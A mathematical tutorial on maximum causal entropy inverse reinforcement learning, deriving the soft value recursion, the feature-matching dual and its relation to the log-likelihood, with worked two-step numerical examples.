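# The maximum causal entropy log-likelihood in inverse reinforcement learning, and the reward it recovers

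## How demonstrations are modelled as noisy, near-optimal choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward, a number that scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, an analyst starts with a record of someone driving a car or steering a ship and looks for the reward that explains what they did. Inverse optimal control, a closely related problem in control engineering, dates back to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964.

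People use inverse reinforcement learning because rewards are hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that even inserting a peg into a hole from camera images requires a non-trivial reward, and that walking and driving are easy to demonstrate but hard to write rewards for. The primer covers maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, then the most popular method. This method models the demonstrator as someone who usually takes good actions, and who takes worse ones with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the loss in value. The analyst looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. The method's convex loss equals the negative log-likelihood of the data only under certain conditions. Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, in which case no amount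 of data can distinguish them.

### The decision process and the inverse problem

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts in steps t = 1, 2, …, T. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), which may also depend on t. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, this probability doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of ships heading for a port. The states are squares on a grid and the actions are the four compass directions. If the dynamics are random, a ship that steers north may move zero, one or two squares.

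A policy π gives the probability πₜ(a | s) of each action in each state at each step. A trajectory τ is the full record of one run, (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …) up to step T. Its probability under a policy is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's:

P(τ) = P(s₁) · ∏ₜ πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) · ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Most of the theory assumes a linear reward, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a vector of features that the analyst chooses in advance (for a driver, say, the miles of motorway and the number of left turns) and θ is a vector of unknown weights. The feature expectation of a policy is the expected sum of φ along a trajectory. The occupancy measure μₜ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t. The expected total reward is the sum of r(s, a) μₜ(s, a) over all states, actions and steps, which for a linear reward equals the dot product of θ and the feature expectation.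 Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn the same expected reward whatever θ is. This means an imitator who matches the demonstrator's feature expectation does as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even without knowing θ.

In the inverse problem, the analyst knows every part of the decision process except the reward and wants to estimate θ from n demonstrated trajectories. Without further assumptions, many rewards fit the demonstrations. As Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, even a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

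### Why exact optimality is a poor model of data

One could assume that the demonstrator acts optimally and compute the optimal policy by working backwards. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s plus the expected value of the next state, and let V(s) be the largest Q(s, a) over the available actions. An optimal agent only takes actions that attain this maximum.

If a demonstrator is assumed never to choose suboptimally, then a single choice out of ten thousand that is suboptimal under some reward gives the whole data set probability zero under that reward. A driver who turns left at a junction on Monday and right on Tuesday, with the same destination and traffic, rules out every reward except those that make the two turns equally good. Enough inconsistencies of this kind leave only trivial rewards, such as one that is zero everywhere. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in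 *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, make the same point about features, writing that usually no optimal policy matches the demonstrated feature averages, though many stochastic policies do.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues modelled choices as noisy to allow for both human error and a planning model that captures only some of what the demonstrator responds to. A driver who avoids a street because of roadworks, for example, appears irrational if the model leaves out roadworks. The randomness therefore represents both the demonstrator's mistakes and the analyst's omissions, and the choice data are not labelled to distinguish the two.

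### The soft value recursion

The remedy is to give the modelled agent a reason to randomise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's objective as

J(r, π) = expected total reward + β · H(π),

where H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy: the expected sum over time of the entropy of the action given the current state. Entropy here is −Σ p log p with natural logarithms, which is zero for a certain choice and log 2 for a fair choice between two actions. The temperature β > 0 sets how much the agent values randomness against reward.

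Consider the last step first. The agent in state s wants action probabilities p(a) that maximise Σ p(a)Q(s, a) − β Σ p(a) log p(a). Define

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β) and π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

V(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities π(a | s) sum to one. Substituting Q = V + β log π into the objective gives V(s) − β·KL(p, π), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is zero when p = π and positive otherwise, so the maximum of the objective is V(s), and the agent reaches it only by choosing p = π.

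Earlier steps repeat the argument with the future folded into Q:

Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′), with V = 0 after step T.

One pass from step T back to step 1 yields the whole policy. This is the ordinary recursion for optimal control with log-sum-exp in place of the maximum, which is why people call V the soft value and π the soft-optimal policy. Every action has positive probability under every bounded reward, so a finite record of possible choices can make a reward improbable but can't rule it out completely.

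As β falls towards zero, V approaches the ordinary maximum and the agent approaches exact optimality. As β grows, the agent's choices approach a uniform draw. How often the agent takes one action relative to another depends on the gap in their values divided by β. If one action is worth β more than another, the agent takes it e ≈ 2.7 times as often. Doubling both the reward and β leaves the policy unchanged, so the two scales cannot be inferred separately from choices alone. Much of the literature, including Ziebart and colleagues, Heim, and Gleave and Toyer, therefore sets β = 1, so that the size of θ represents the scale of the reward relative to the noise.

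Instead of using the soft recursion, some earlier methods computed Q with the hard maximum and then drew actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). In an example from the 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road that later forks. With hard values, the two roads out of A have equal value, so the separate route gets probability 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. With soft values at β = 1, the fork adds log 2 to the value of the shared road, so that road gets probability 2/3 and each route gets 1/3. Equal probabilities seem right for a driver choosing among whole routes. But splitting one action into two identical copies can also raise the soft value of the state by as much as β log 2, although the agent gains nothing, so the analyst's list of actions is part of the model of behaviour.

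### A two-step example

A small example illustrates all of this with numbers. It has two steps, two states x and y, two actions a and b, and β = 1. The agent starts in x. At step 1 both actions have reward zero; a always leads to y, and b leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each. At step 2 action a has reward θx in state x and θy in state y, while b has reward zero in both. The feature vector is therefore (1, 0) for taking a in x at step 2, (0, 1) for taking a in y at step 2, and (0, 0) otherwise.

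Take θ = (2, 4). Working backwards:

- V₂(x) = log(e² + 1) ≈ 2.127
- V₂(y) = log(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 4.018
- Q₁(x, a) = V₂(y) ≈ 4.018
- Q₁(x, b) = ½V₂(x) + ½V₂(y) ≈ 3.073
- V₁(x) = log(exp Q₁(x, a) + exp Q₁(x, b)) ≈ 4.346

At step 1 the agent takes a with probability exp(4.018 − 4.346) ≈ 0.720 and b with probability 0.280. At step 2 it takes a with probability 0.881 in x and 0.982 in y. An optimal agent would always take a. At β = 0.25 the probability of taking a at step 1 rises to 0.982, and at β = 4 it drops to 0.542.

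The feature expectation of this policy is about (0.123, 0.845), so the agent collects θx in about 12 of every 100 runs and θy in 84 or 85. The expected reward is 2 × 0.123 + 4 × 0.845 ≈ 3.625, and the causal entropy is 0.721. V₁(x) is the sum of the expected reward and the causal entropy.

### Causal entropy and the entropy of trajectories

The adjective "causal" marks a choice about what the modelled agent knows. In their 2010 paper Ziebart and colleagues define the causal entropy as

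H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

so that each action enters with its uncertainty given the past and the present. With Markov dynamics and a Markov policy this reduces to the sum of H(aₜ | sₜ). Ordinary conditional entropy, H(A | S), would condition each action on all the states, including those that come after it. Later states give earlier actions away. In the two-step example, a run that is still in x at step 2 must have begun with b. Given only the starting state, the first action has entropy 0.593; given the state at step 2 as well, 0.382. An agent at step 1 does not have that information, and a model of its choices should not use it.

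There is also the entropy of the trajectory as a whole, states and actions together. The chain rule for entropy splits it, for a fixed starting state, into

H(S, A) = Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

H(S, A) is the sum of the causal entropy and a term for the randomness of the transitions. In the example, the causal entropy is 0.721 and the transition term is 0.194, which is the probability of b (0.280) times log 2. An agent that maximised reward plus H(S, A) would receive a bonus for actions with unpredictable results, and Gleave and Toyer reject this objective for that reason. The extra log 2 would raise the value of b at step 1 from 3.073 to 3.766 and its probability from 0.280 to 0.437, even though b produces no more reward than before. An analyst who fitted such a model would misjudge from the agent's behaviour how strongly it prefers y to x.

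Ziebart and colleagues modelled distributions over whole trajectories in 2008 and moved to the causal version in 2010. For deterministic dynamics, the 2008 model gives each path a probability proportional to exp(reward of the path). This agrees with the soft-optimal policy from a given starting state, since the transition term vanishes. For random dynamics, they imagined drawing the outcome of every action in advance, applied the deterministic formula given those outcomes, and averaged the results, which differs from maximising H(S, A). In the example, this describes an agent who sees the coin before choosing and takes b with probability 0.131 if it would lead to x and 0.5 if it would lead to y. Because the average is intractable in large problems, they replaced it with an approximation that weights each path by exp(reward) times its transition probabilities, assuming that transition randomness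 has little effect on behaviour.

| Model of the agent at θ = (2, 4), β = 1 | Probability of b at step 1 |
|---|---|
| Causal entropy (soft recursion) | 0.280 |
| Path model of 2008, averaged over outcomes | 0.316 |
| Path model of 2008, tractable approximation | 0.365 |
| Entropy of the whole trajectory | 0.437 |

The approximation can be badly wrong because a high enough reward can offset a transition's low probability. In the example, its path probabilities imply that b leads to y 87 per cent of the time, although the coin is fair. Gleave and Toyer describe a more extreme case, simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe path, or try a shortcut that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, and at β = 1, the path approximation gives the shortcut a probability of about one third. Under the soft recursion, the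 shortcut has a value of −49.5 and a probability of about 10⁻²². Gleave and Toyer point out that, with strong enough discounting of later rewards, the path approximation makes the shortcut more likely than the safe path.

Causal entropy has since become the standard choice when transitions are random. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to games with very many interacting agents and no final step, replacing the sum over time with a long-run average per step.

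### The action likelihood and the log loss

With a probability for every choice, the analyst can score a reward by how well it predicts the demonstrations. The action likelihood of a trajectory is ∏ₜ πₜ(aₜ | sₜ), where π is the soft-optimal policy of the reward in question and the states are those the demonstrator actually visited. The full probability of the trajectory also contains the starting and transition probabilities, but these do not depend on θ and so have no influence on which θ comes out best. The log loss over n demonstrations is

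L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log πₜ(aₜⁱ | sₜⁱ),

where i runs over the demonstrations. By the form of the soft-optimal policy, each term −log π equals (V − Q)/β, the shortfall of the chosen action's value from the soft value of the state, in units of β.

Suppose we have two demonstrations of the two-step process. In the first, the agent takes a, reaches y and takes a again. In the second, it takes b, stays in x and then takes a. At θ = (2, 4), the first has loss 0.328 + 0.018 = 0.346 and the second 1.274 + 0.127 = 1.401, for an average of 0.874. At θ = (0, 0), both actions are equally likely at every step and the average loss is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386, so (2, 4) predicts the two demonstrations better. If the model assumed that the agent always chose optimally, the second demonstration alone would make the loss at (2, 4) infinite.

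The log loss makes sense even if the demonstrator doesn't choose in this way. The problem is well-specified if the demonstrator's behaviour is soft-optimal for some reward in the chosen class, and θ can then represent a reward the demonstrator had. Otherwise, the problem is misspecified. Minimising the loss still selects the soft-optimal policy that best predicts the choices, but its weights then summarise behaviour under an assumed kind of noise, and an analyst who assumed another kind could get different weights.

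## Proof that matching features is the dual of minimising a convex loss

The log loss follows from assuming that the demonstrator takes actions with probability exponential in their value. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) instead took only the demonstrator's average features as given, looked for the most random policy with the same averages, and showed that this policy has the exponential form. The reward weights θ are then Lagrange multipliers, and finding them means minimising a convex loss. In expectation this loss is β times the log loss, so with unlimited data minimising either one gives the same reward.

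### The matching problem

Let φ(π) be the feature expectation of a policy π, let πᴱ be the demonstrator's policy, and let φ̂ be the average, over the demonstrations, of the features summed along each trajectory. The primal problem is:

maximise H(π) over all policies π, subject to φ(π) = φ̂.

We assume for now that φ̂ equals φ(πᴱ), as it would with unlimited data. Matching the demonstrator's features guarantees the demonstrator's return whatever the reward weights are. Conversely, if the two feature expectations differ by a vector d, the reward with weights d gives returns that differ by |d|². Matching features is therefore equivalent to earning equal return under every reward linear in the features. It guarantees nothing about rewards that depend on something the features leave out.

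Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the guarantee with a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hover controller and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. Matching quadratic features gives the same cost as the demonstrations under every quadratic cost function. Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, learned a cost whose optimal controller performed poorly on the true cost, because no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features. The optimal controller for the entropy method's learned cost did at least as well as the noisy flights. This follows because, with quadratic costs, the soft-optimal policy is an optimal controller plus Gaussian noise, and removing the noise can only lower the true cost.

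Usually many policies match the same features. Take the earlier two-step process, whose two features record taking a at step 2 in x and in y, and suppose φ̂ = (0.1, 0.5). One policy with these features takes b at step 1 with probability 0.2, then takes a always in x and with probability 5/9 in y. Another always takes b at step 1, then takes a with probability 1/5 in x and always in y. Since the features alone give no reason to prefer either policy, we choose among the matching policies by maximising causal entropy.

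### Convex in the occupancy measure but not in the policy

Gleave and Toyer note that the primal problem is not convex in general, and the two policies above show why. The first feature expectation is half the product of two unknowns, the probability of b at step 1 and the probability of a in x, so it is not linear in the action probabilities. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies that match the features can therefore give a policy that doesn't match them.

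| Policy | b at step 1 | a in x | a in y | Feature expectation | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 1 | 0.556 | (0.1, 0.5) | 1.119 |
| Second | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.250 |
| Average of their action probabilities | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.778 | (0.18, 0.544) | 1.246 |
| Average of their occupancy measures | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.714 | (0.1, 0.5) | 1.283 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.643 | (0.1, 0.5) | 1.347 |

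Averaging occupancy measures instead does preserve the features. A set of non-negative numbers μₜ(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies two linear conditions:

- Σₐ μ₁(s, a) = P(s₁ = s)
- Σₐ μₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) μₜ(s, a), where the sum on the right runs over s and a.

The probability of being in state s at time t is μₜ(s) = Σₐ μₜ(s, a). It must match the initial state distribution at the first step, and at each later step it must equal the total probability of moving into that state from the previous step. The policy is μₜ(s, a) / μₜ(s). The feature expectation, Σ φ(s, a) μₜ(s, a), is linear in μ, so the matching constraint is linear too.

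It remains to show that the causal entropy is concave in μ. In these variables it is

H = −Σ μₜ(s, a) log(μₜ(s, a)/μₜ(s)).

If an agent tosses a fair coin before the first step to choose which of two policies to follow for the whole run, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures. The entropy of its actions is the average of the two policies' causal entropies for an observer who sees the coin and the current state, and the causal entropy of the averaged measure for an observer who sees only the current state. Extra information cannot raise entropy on average, so the causal entropy of the averaged measure is at least as large as the average of the two causal entropies, as concavity requires. In the table, the first two entropies average 0.684, while the policy recovered from the averaged occupancy measure has entropy 1.283.

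Maximising a concave function under linear constraints is a convex problem. Ziebart and colleagues also call the problem convex, which doesn't contradict Gleave and Toyer because Ziebart and colleagues use yet another set of variables. They have one variable for each possible sequence of states and actions, equal to the product of all the action probabilities along that sequence. The objective is concave in these products and the constraints are linear, but there are far more variables. With ten states, four actions and twenty steps, there are about 10³² sequences, compared with 800 entries in the occupancy measure.

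### The Lagrangian and the soft value recursion

Multiply the objective by β, which doesn't change the solution, and add one multiplier θᵢ for each feature:

Λ(π, θ) = β H(π) + θ·(φ(π) − φ̂).

If a policy satisfies the constraint, the second term vanishes and Λ = β H(π); otherwise, we can make Λ arbitrarily negative by choosing θ. The primal problem is therefore to minimise Λ over θ for each π, then maximise the result over π. The dual problem is to maximise Λ over π for each θ, then minimise the result over θ.

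For a fixed θ, θ·φ(π) is the expected total reward of π under r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). Adding β H(π) gives the entropy-regularised objective J from the choice model, so

Λ(π, θ) = J(r, π) − θ·φ̂.

The last term doesn't depend on π. Maximising Λ over policies is ordinary entropy-regularised planning, with the multipliers as reward weights.

Gleave and Toyer derive the soft-optimal policy by differentiating Λ with respect to every action probability. Let ρₜ(s) be the probability of reaching s at step t, and let νₜ(s) be a further multiplier that makes the action probabilities in s sum to one. Let Qₜ(s, a) be θ·φ(s, a) plus the expected sum, over later steps, of θ·φ − β log π. Setting the derivative to zero gives

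ρₜ(s) · [Qₜ(s, a) − β log πₜ(a | s) − β] + νₜ(s) = 0.

Dividing by ρₜ(s) and writing Vₜ(s) = β − νₜ(s)/ρₜ(s) turns this into β log πₜ(a | s) = Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s). The probabilities sum to one only if

Vₜ(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s, a)/β).

The average of Q − β log π over the policy's actions in a state is V, so the long sum over later steps inside Q collapses into one expectation:

Qₜ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

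This is the soft value recursion. The soft value comes from requiring the probabilities to sum to one. Because the problem isn't convex in π, a zero derivative alone doesn't prove a maximum. The earlier argument about a single state completes the proof by showing that no other action probabilities do better.

Write π_θ for the soft-optimal policy of θ, and J*(θ) for the value it attains, which is the average of V₁(s₁) over starting states. The dual loss is

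D(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·φ̂.

The dual loss is the best entropy-regularised value available under θ minus the average reward that θ assigns to the demonstrations. A reward has a low dual loss if the demonstrations score nearly as well under it as an agent trained to optimise it, counting the agent's entropy bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour start from this form and call the problem min-max inverse reinforcement learning. They point out that generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy against a classifier, has the same min-max basis.

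### Convexity, and what a zero gradient means

For a fixed policy, Λ(π, θ) is a constant, β H(π), plus a linear function of θ. The dual loss is the maximum of these functions over all policies, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. To check this directly, take a point θ between θ₁ and θ₂, with θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂. Since Λ is affine in θ,

D(θ) = λ Λ(π_θ, θ₁) + (1 − λ) Λ(π_θ, θ₂) ≤ λ D(θ₁) + (1 − λ) D(θ₂).

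The inequality holds because D(θ₁) and D(θ₂) are maxima over a set of policies that includes π_θ. The proof requires the reward to be linear in its parameters, but it doesn't require deterministic transitions or a rational demonstrator. The dual loss is convex in the reward function itself, but generally not in the weights of a neural network that produces the reward. Gleave and Toyer add that feature matching no longer justifies the method when the reward is non-linear, though they report that using such a reward appears to work well in practice.

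The same affine functions give the gradient. The policy π_θ is available at any other point θ′ as well, so

D(θ′) ≥ Λ(π_θ, θ′) = D(θ) + (θ′ − θ)·(φ(π_θ) − φ̂).

The right-hand side is a plane that touches D at θ and lies on or below it everywhere. With β > 0, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove by backward induction that J* is differentiable, so the slope of this plane is the gradient:

∇D(θ) = φ(π_θ) − φ̂.

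It is zero exactly when the soft-optimal policy matches the features. By convexity, any such θ is a global minimum.

Take as demonstrator the agent from the worked example with true weights (2, 4) and β = 1, whose feature expectation is (0.123, 0.845). The dual loss at three candidate rewards is:

| θ | J*(θ) | θ·φ̂ | Dual loss D(θ) | Features of π_θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | (0.125, 0.375) |
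| (4, 2) | 3.401 | 2.182 | 1.219 | (0.354, 0.564) |
| (2, 4) | 4.346 | 3.625 | 0.721 | (0.123, 0.845) |

At θ = (0, 0), the modelled agent chooses at random and takes action a in state y too rarely, so a gradient step raises θy and leaves θx almost unchanged. At (4, 2), the agent ends in state x too often, so a step lowers θx and raises θy. At (2, 4), the agent's expected features match the demonstrated ones, and the loss is at its minimum.

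If the gradient of D vanishes at θ*, the policy π_θ* also solves the primal problem. For any policy π that matches the features, Λ(π, θ) = β H(π), so D(θ) ≥ β H(π) for every θ. Because the gradient vanishes at θ*, π_θ* matches the features and D(θ*) = β H(π_θ*). Hence no matching policy has more causal entropy than π_θ*, and the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value. This argument assumes that a minimiser exists. Ziebart and colleagues guarantee this by requiring that some policy achieve the prescribed features and that the solution give every action positive probability. If only a deterministic policy can match the features, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and no finite θ attains its infimum.

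The multipliers also measure sensitivity to the targets, since raising φ̂ᵢ slightly changes the largest attainable β H at the rate −θᵢ. For the target (0.1, 0.5), the solution is θ ≈ (−0.21, 0.59). Random choice would give (0.125, 0.375), so the demonstrator takes a in x slightly less often than chance and a in y more often, which is why the first weight is negative and the second is positive. The weights are all zero only if random behaviour already matches the data.

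Convexity is harder to keep when several agents learn at once. Ziebart and colleagues found that maximising the joint causal entropy of several agents brings products of their policies into the matching constraints, unless the agents share one utility function. They instead updated one agent at a time, which does not guarantee reaching the optimum. In June 2026, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* recovered a convex problem for very large populations by fixing the population's state distribution to the one observed in the demonstrations. Each agent then faces fixed transition probabilities, and because the state probabilities are also fixed, the causal entropy is the ordinary entropy of the occupancy measure plus a linear term. The paper proves that feasible policies correspond one to one with feasible occupancy measures and that there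 is no duality gap. Its dual replaces the soft recursion with extra multipliers on the flow conditions, which appear in the policy where the value of the next state would otherwise be. Because its features match the demonstrator's, the fitted policy earns the same long-run average reward as the demonstrator's policy, which was optimal against that population. The fitted policy therefore also forms an equilibrium with the population. The paper assumes that the analyst knows the population distribution and the feature averages exactly, and that behaviour settles into a stable long-run pattern under every policy.

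### The dual loss is the expected log loss

The dual loss contains no explicit probabilities of actions, yet it equals β times the expected log loss. Start with a single action. The soft-optimal policy and the soft value recursion give

−β log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Σ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

Now take the expectation over trajectories of the demonstrator, who acts in the same environment. The next state follows the distribution P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ), so the last term has the same expectation as Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁), the value of the state actually reached. Summing over t, each value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and V is zero after step T. What remains is the average of V₁(s₁) minus the expected total reward:

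β · E[−Σₜ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ)] = J*(θ) − θ·φ(πᴱ).

The right-hand side is the dual loss with φ̂ = φ(πᴱ). The demonstrator need not be soft-optimal, or even choose actions using only the current state, but the proof does require an expectation over the transitions. With finitely many demonstrations and random transitions, the average value of the states reached may differ from its expectation under the model, in which case the two losses differ.

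Gleave and Toyer show that if the reward at time t is discounted by γᵗ, the log-probability of the action at time t must be multiplied by the same factor. The resulting "discounted likelihood" does not correspond to a normalised probability distribution, so minimising the discounted dual loss is not maximum likelihood in the usual sense.

The expected log loss splits into a part that depends on θ and a part that doesn't. The ratio of a trajectory's probability under πᴱ to its probability under π_θ contains only action probabilities, since the transition probabilities cancel. Therefore

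D(θ) = β · KL(Pᴱ, P_θ) + β H(πᴱ),

where Pᴱ and P_θ are the distributions over trajectories of the demonstrator and of the soft-optimal policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour express the same fact as a statement about regret: the demonstrator's shortfall from the best entropy-regularised value under θ equals β times this trajectory KL divergence. In the table above, the demonstrator's causal entropy is 0.721, so the divergence is 0.665 at (0, 0), 0.497 at (4, 2) and zero at (2, 4).

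Minimising the dual loss therefore picks the soft-optimal policy closest to the demonstrator in trajectory KL divergence. If the problem is well-specified, the smallest divergence is zero. If it's misspecified, combining this formula with D(θ*) = β H(π_θ*) gives the remaining distance exactly:

KL(Pᴱ, P_θ*) = H(π_θ*) − H(πᴱ).

The fitted policy is at least as random as the demonstrator, and the excess entropy measures how badly it fits. The two policies with features (0.1, 0.5) both lead to θ ≈ (−0.21, 0.59), because the dual loss depends on the demonstrations only through φ̂. The fitted policy has entropy 1.347, which exceeds the first policy's by 0.228 and the second's by 1.097. Because it matches the features of both, it earns the same return as they do under linear rewards, but it can still behave quite differently. For example, it takes b at step 1 less than half the time, while the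 second demonstrator always takes it.

### Maximum entropy as the best worst-case forecast

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a reason, in terms of prediction, for picking the most random policy. A forecaster announces a probability for each possible outcome, and an opponent chooses the true distribution from a known set. The forecaster's loss is minus the log of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. When the set consists of all distributions with certain prescribed averages, the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss is the distribution in the set with the most entropy. Grünwald and Dawid trace this result back at least to work by Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

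In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues extended this to decisions over time. The forecaster now predicts each action from the past and the current state, and the opponent may choose any behaviour with feature expectation φ̂ in the known environment. The identity for the expected log loss makes the proof short. Let θ* minimise the dual loss and let the forecaster predict with π_θ*. The forecaster's expected loss is

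(J*(θ*) − θ*·φ̂)/β = H(π_θ*),

which is the same for every behaviour the opponent may choose. Suppose instead that the forecaster uses some other policy q. The opponent can respond by playing π_θ*, and the expected loss of predicting π_θ* with q is at least H(π_θ*), because no forecast of a distribution does better on average than the distribution itself. So no forecast has a smaller worst case.

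In the example, predicting with the fitted policy gives an expected loss of 1.347 whichever of the two policies generates the behaviour. Predicting with the first policy gives an expected loss of only 1.119 if the first policy generates the behaviour, but an infinite one if the second does. This is because the first policy gives probability zero to taking b in x at step 2, which the second policy often does.

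Ziebart and colleagues prove the guarantee for causal entropy and say that it fails if one maximises the conditional or joint entropy and then averages over future states. The guarantee assumes that the forecaster knows the transition probabilities. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, accordingly describe the task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. The guarantee also assumes that the feature expectation is exact, though in practice it comes from a sample. Finally, it assumes that the opponent may choose any behaviour with those features, including behaviour that no person would show. An analyst who knew more about the demonstrator could rule some of it out and predict better.

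Grünwald and Dawid caution that minimax reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. They present the mathematics as neutral between supporters and critics of the principle. The game also concerns predictions of actions in one environment, so it supports using π_θ* as a forecast but gives no evidence about whether θ* is what the demonstrator wanted.

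### Matching within a tolerance

With a finite sample, φ̂ is only an estimate, and there is little reason to match it exactly. Ziebart and colleagues suggest handling this uncertainty by extending a duality analysis by Dudík and Schapire, which turns it into a penalty on the weights. The derivation takes a few lines. Replace the constraint with ‖φ(π) − φ̂‖ ≤ ε for some norm, and write the mismatch as a separate variable u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε. The Lagrangian becomes

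β H(π) + θ·(φ(π) − φ̂ − u).

Maximising over π gives D(θ) as before. Maximising −θ·u over the permitted mismatches gives ε‖θ‖\*, where ‖θ‖\* is the dual norm, the largest value of θ·u over vectors u of norm one. The new dual problem is to minimise

D(θ) + ε‖θ‖\*.

Allowing each feature to miss its target by up to ε adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. A feature then keeps weight zero if the policy fitted to the others already comes within ε of its target. Allowing a Euclidean distance of ε between the feature vector and its target instead adds ε times the Euclidean length of θ. The squared Euclidean penalty (c/2)‖θ‖² comes from making the constraint soft, by maximising β H(π) − ‖φ(π) − φ̂‖²/(2c). Restricting θ to ‖θ‖ ≤ B, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do with the Euclidean norm, amounts to maximising β H(π) minus B times the mismatch.

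The penalty also keeps the weights finite in many cases where exact matching sends them to infinity. Suppose some policy π comes within δ of φ̂, with δ < ε. Then D(θ) ≥ β H(π) + θ·(φ(π) − φ̂) ≥ −δ‖θ‖\*, so the penalised loss is at least (ε − δ)‖θ‖\*, which grows without bound in every direction. For example, the two demonstrations scored earlier with the log loss have average features (0.5, 0.5), and the only policy that achieves these takes b at step 1 and then always takes a, so no finite θ minimises the unpenalised loss. With β = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1 on each feature, the estimate is about (4.06, 0.73) and the fitted policy has features (0.4, 0.4).

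With the tolerance, the fitted policy's return under a reward with weights w may differ from the demonstrations' average, but by at most ε‖w‖\*. The sampling error in φ̂ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so an analyst can shrink ε at a similar rate.

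## Where the convex loss and the likelihood of the data differ

Tutorials usually present feature matching and maximum likelihood as the same objective, which is correct with unlimited data because the dual loss then equals β times the expected log loss. With a finite sample and random transitions, the two losses can rank rewards differently, so a step that improves one can worsen the other, and the analyst has to choose which to minimize.

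### The residual identity

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the difference as an identity that holds for every single trajectory. Take any run (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) and any reward r, linear or not. The earlier formula for the log loss of a single action contains the expected value of the next state. The transition residual is the value of the state actually reached minus this expectation:

δₜ = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Σ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′).

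In terms of this residual, the formula becomes

−β log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) + δₜ.

Summing over the steps cancels the intermediate values as before and leaves V₁(s₁), minus the total reward, plus the residuals. The dual loss contains J\*, the average of V₁ over all possible starting states, instead of V₁ at the state where this run began. We can treat the draw of the starting state as a transition at time 0, with residual δ₀ = V₁(s₁) − J\*(r). Then

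[J\*(r) − Σₜ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ)] + (δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_{T−1}) = −β Σₜ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ).

The bracket is the dual loss of this run, and the right-hand side is β times the run's negative log-likelihood. Averaging over the demonstrations shows that β times the log loss equals the dual loss plus the average summed residual.

A residual is positive when the environment sends the agent to a better state than expected, as judged by the reward being evaluated. If the real transitions follow P, its mean given the current state and action is zero, whatever policy the demonstrator follows. In a finite sample, the average residual is usually not zero and depends on θ through V, so it changes both the value of the loss and the θ that minimizes it.

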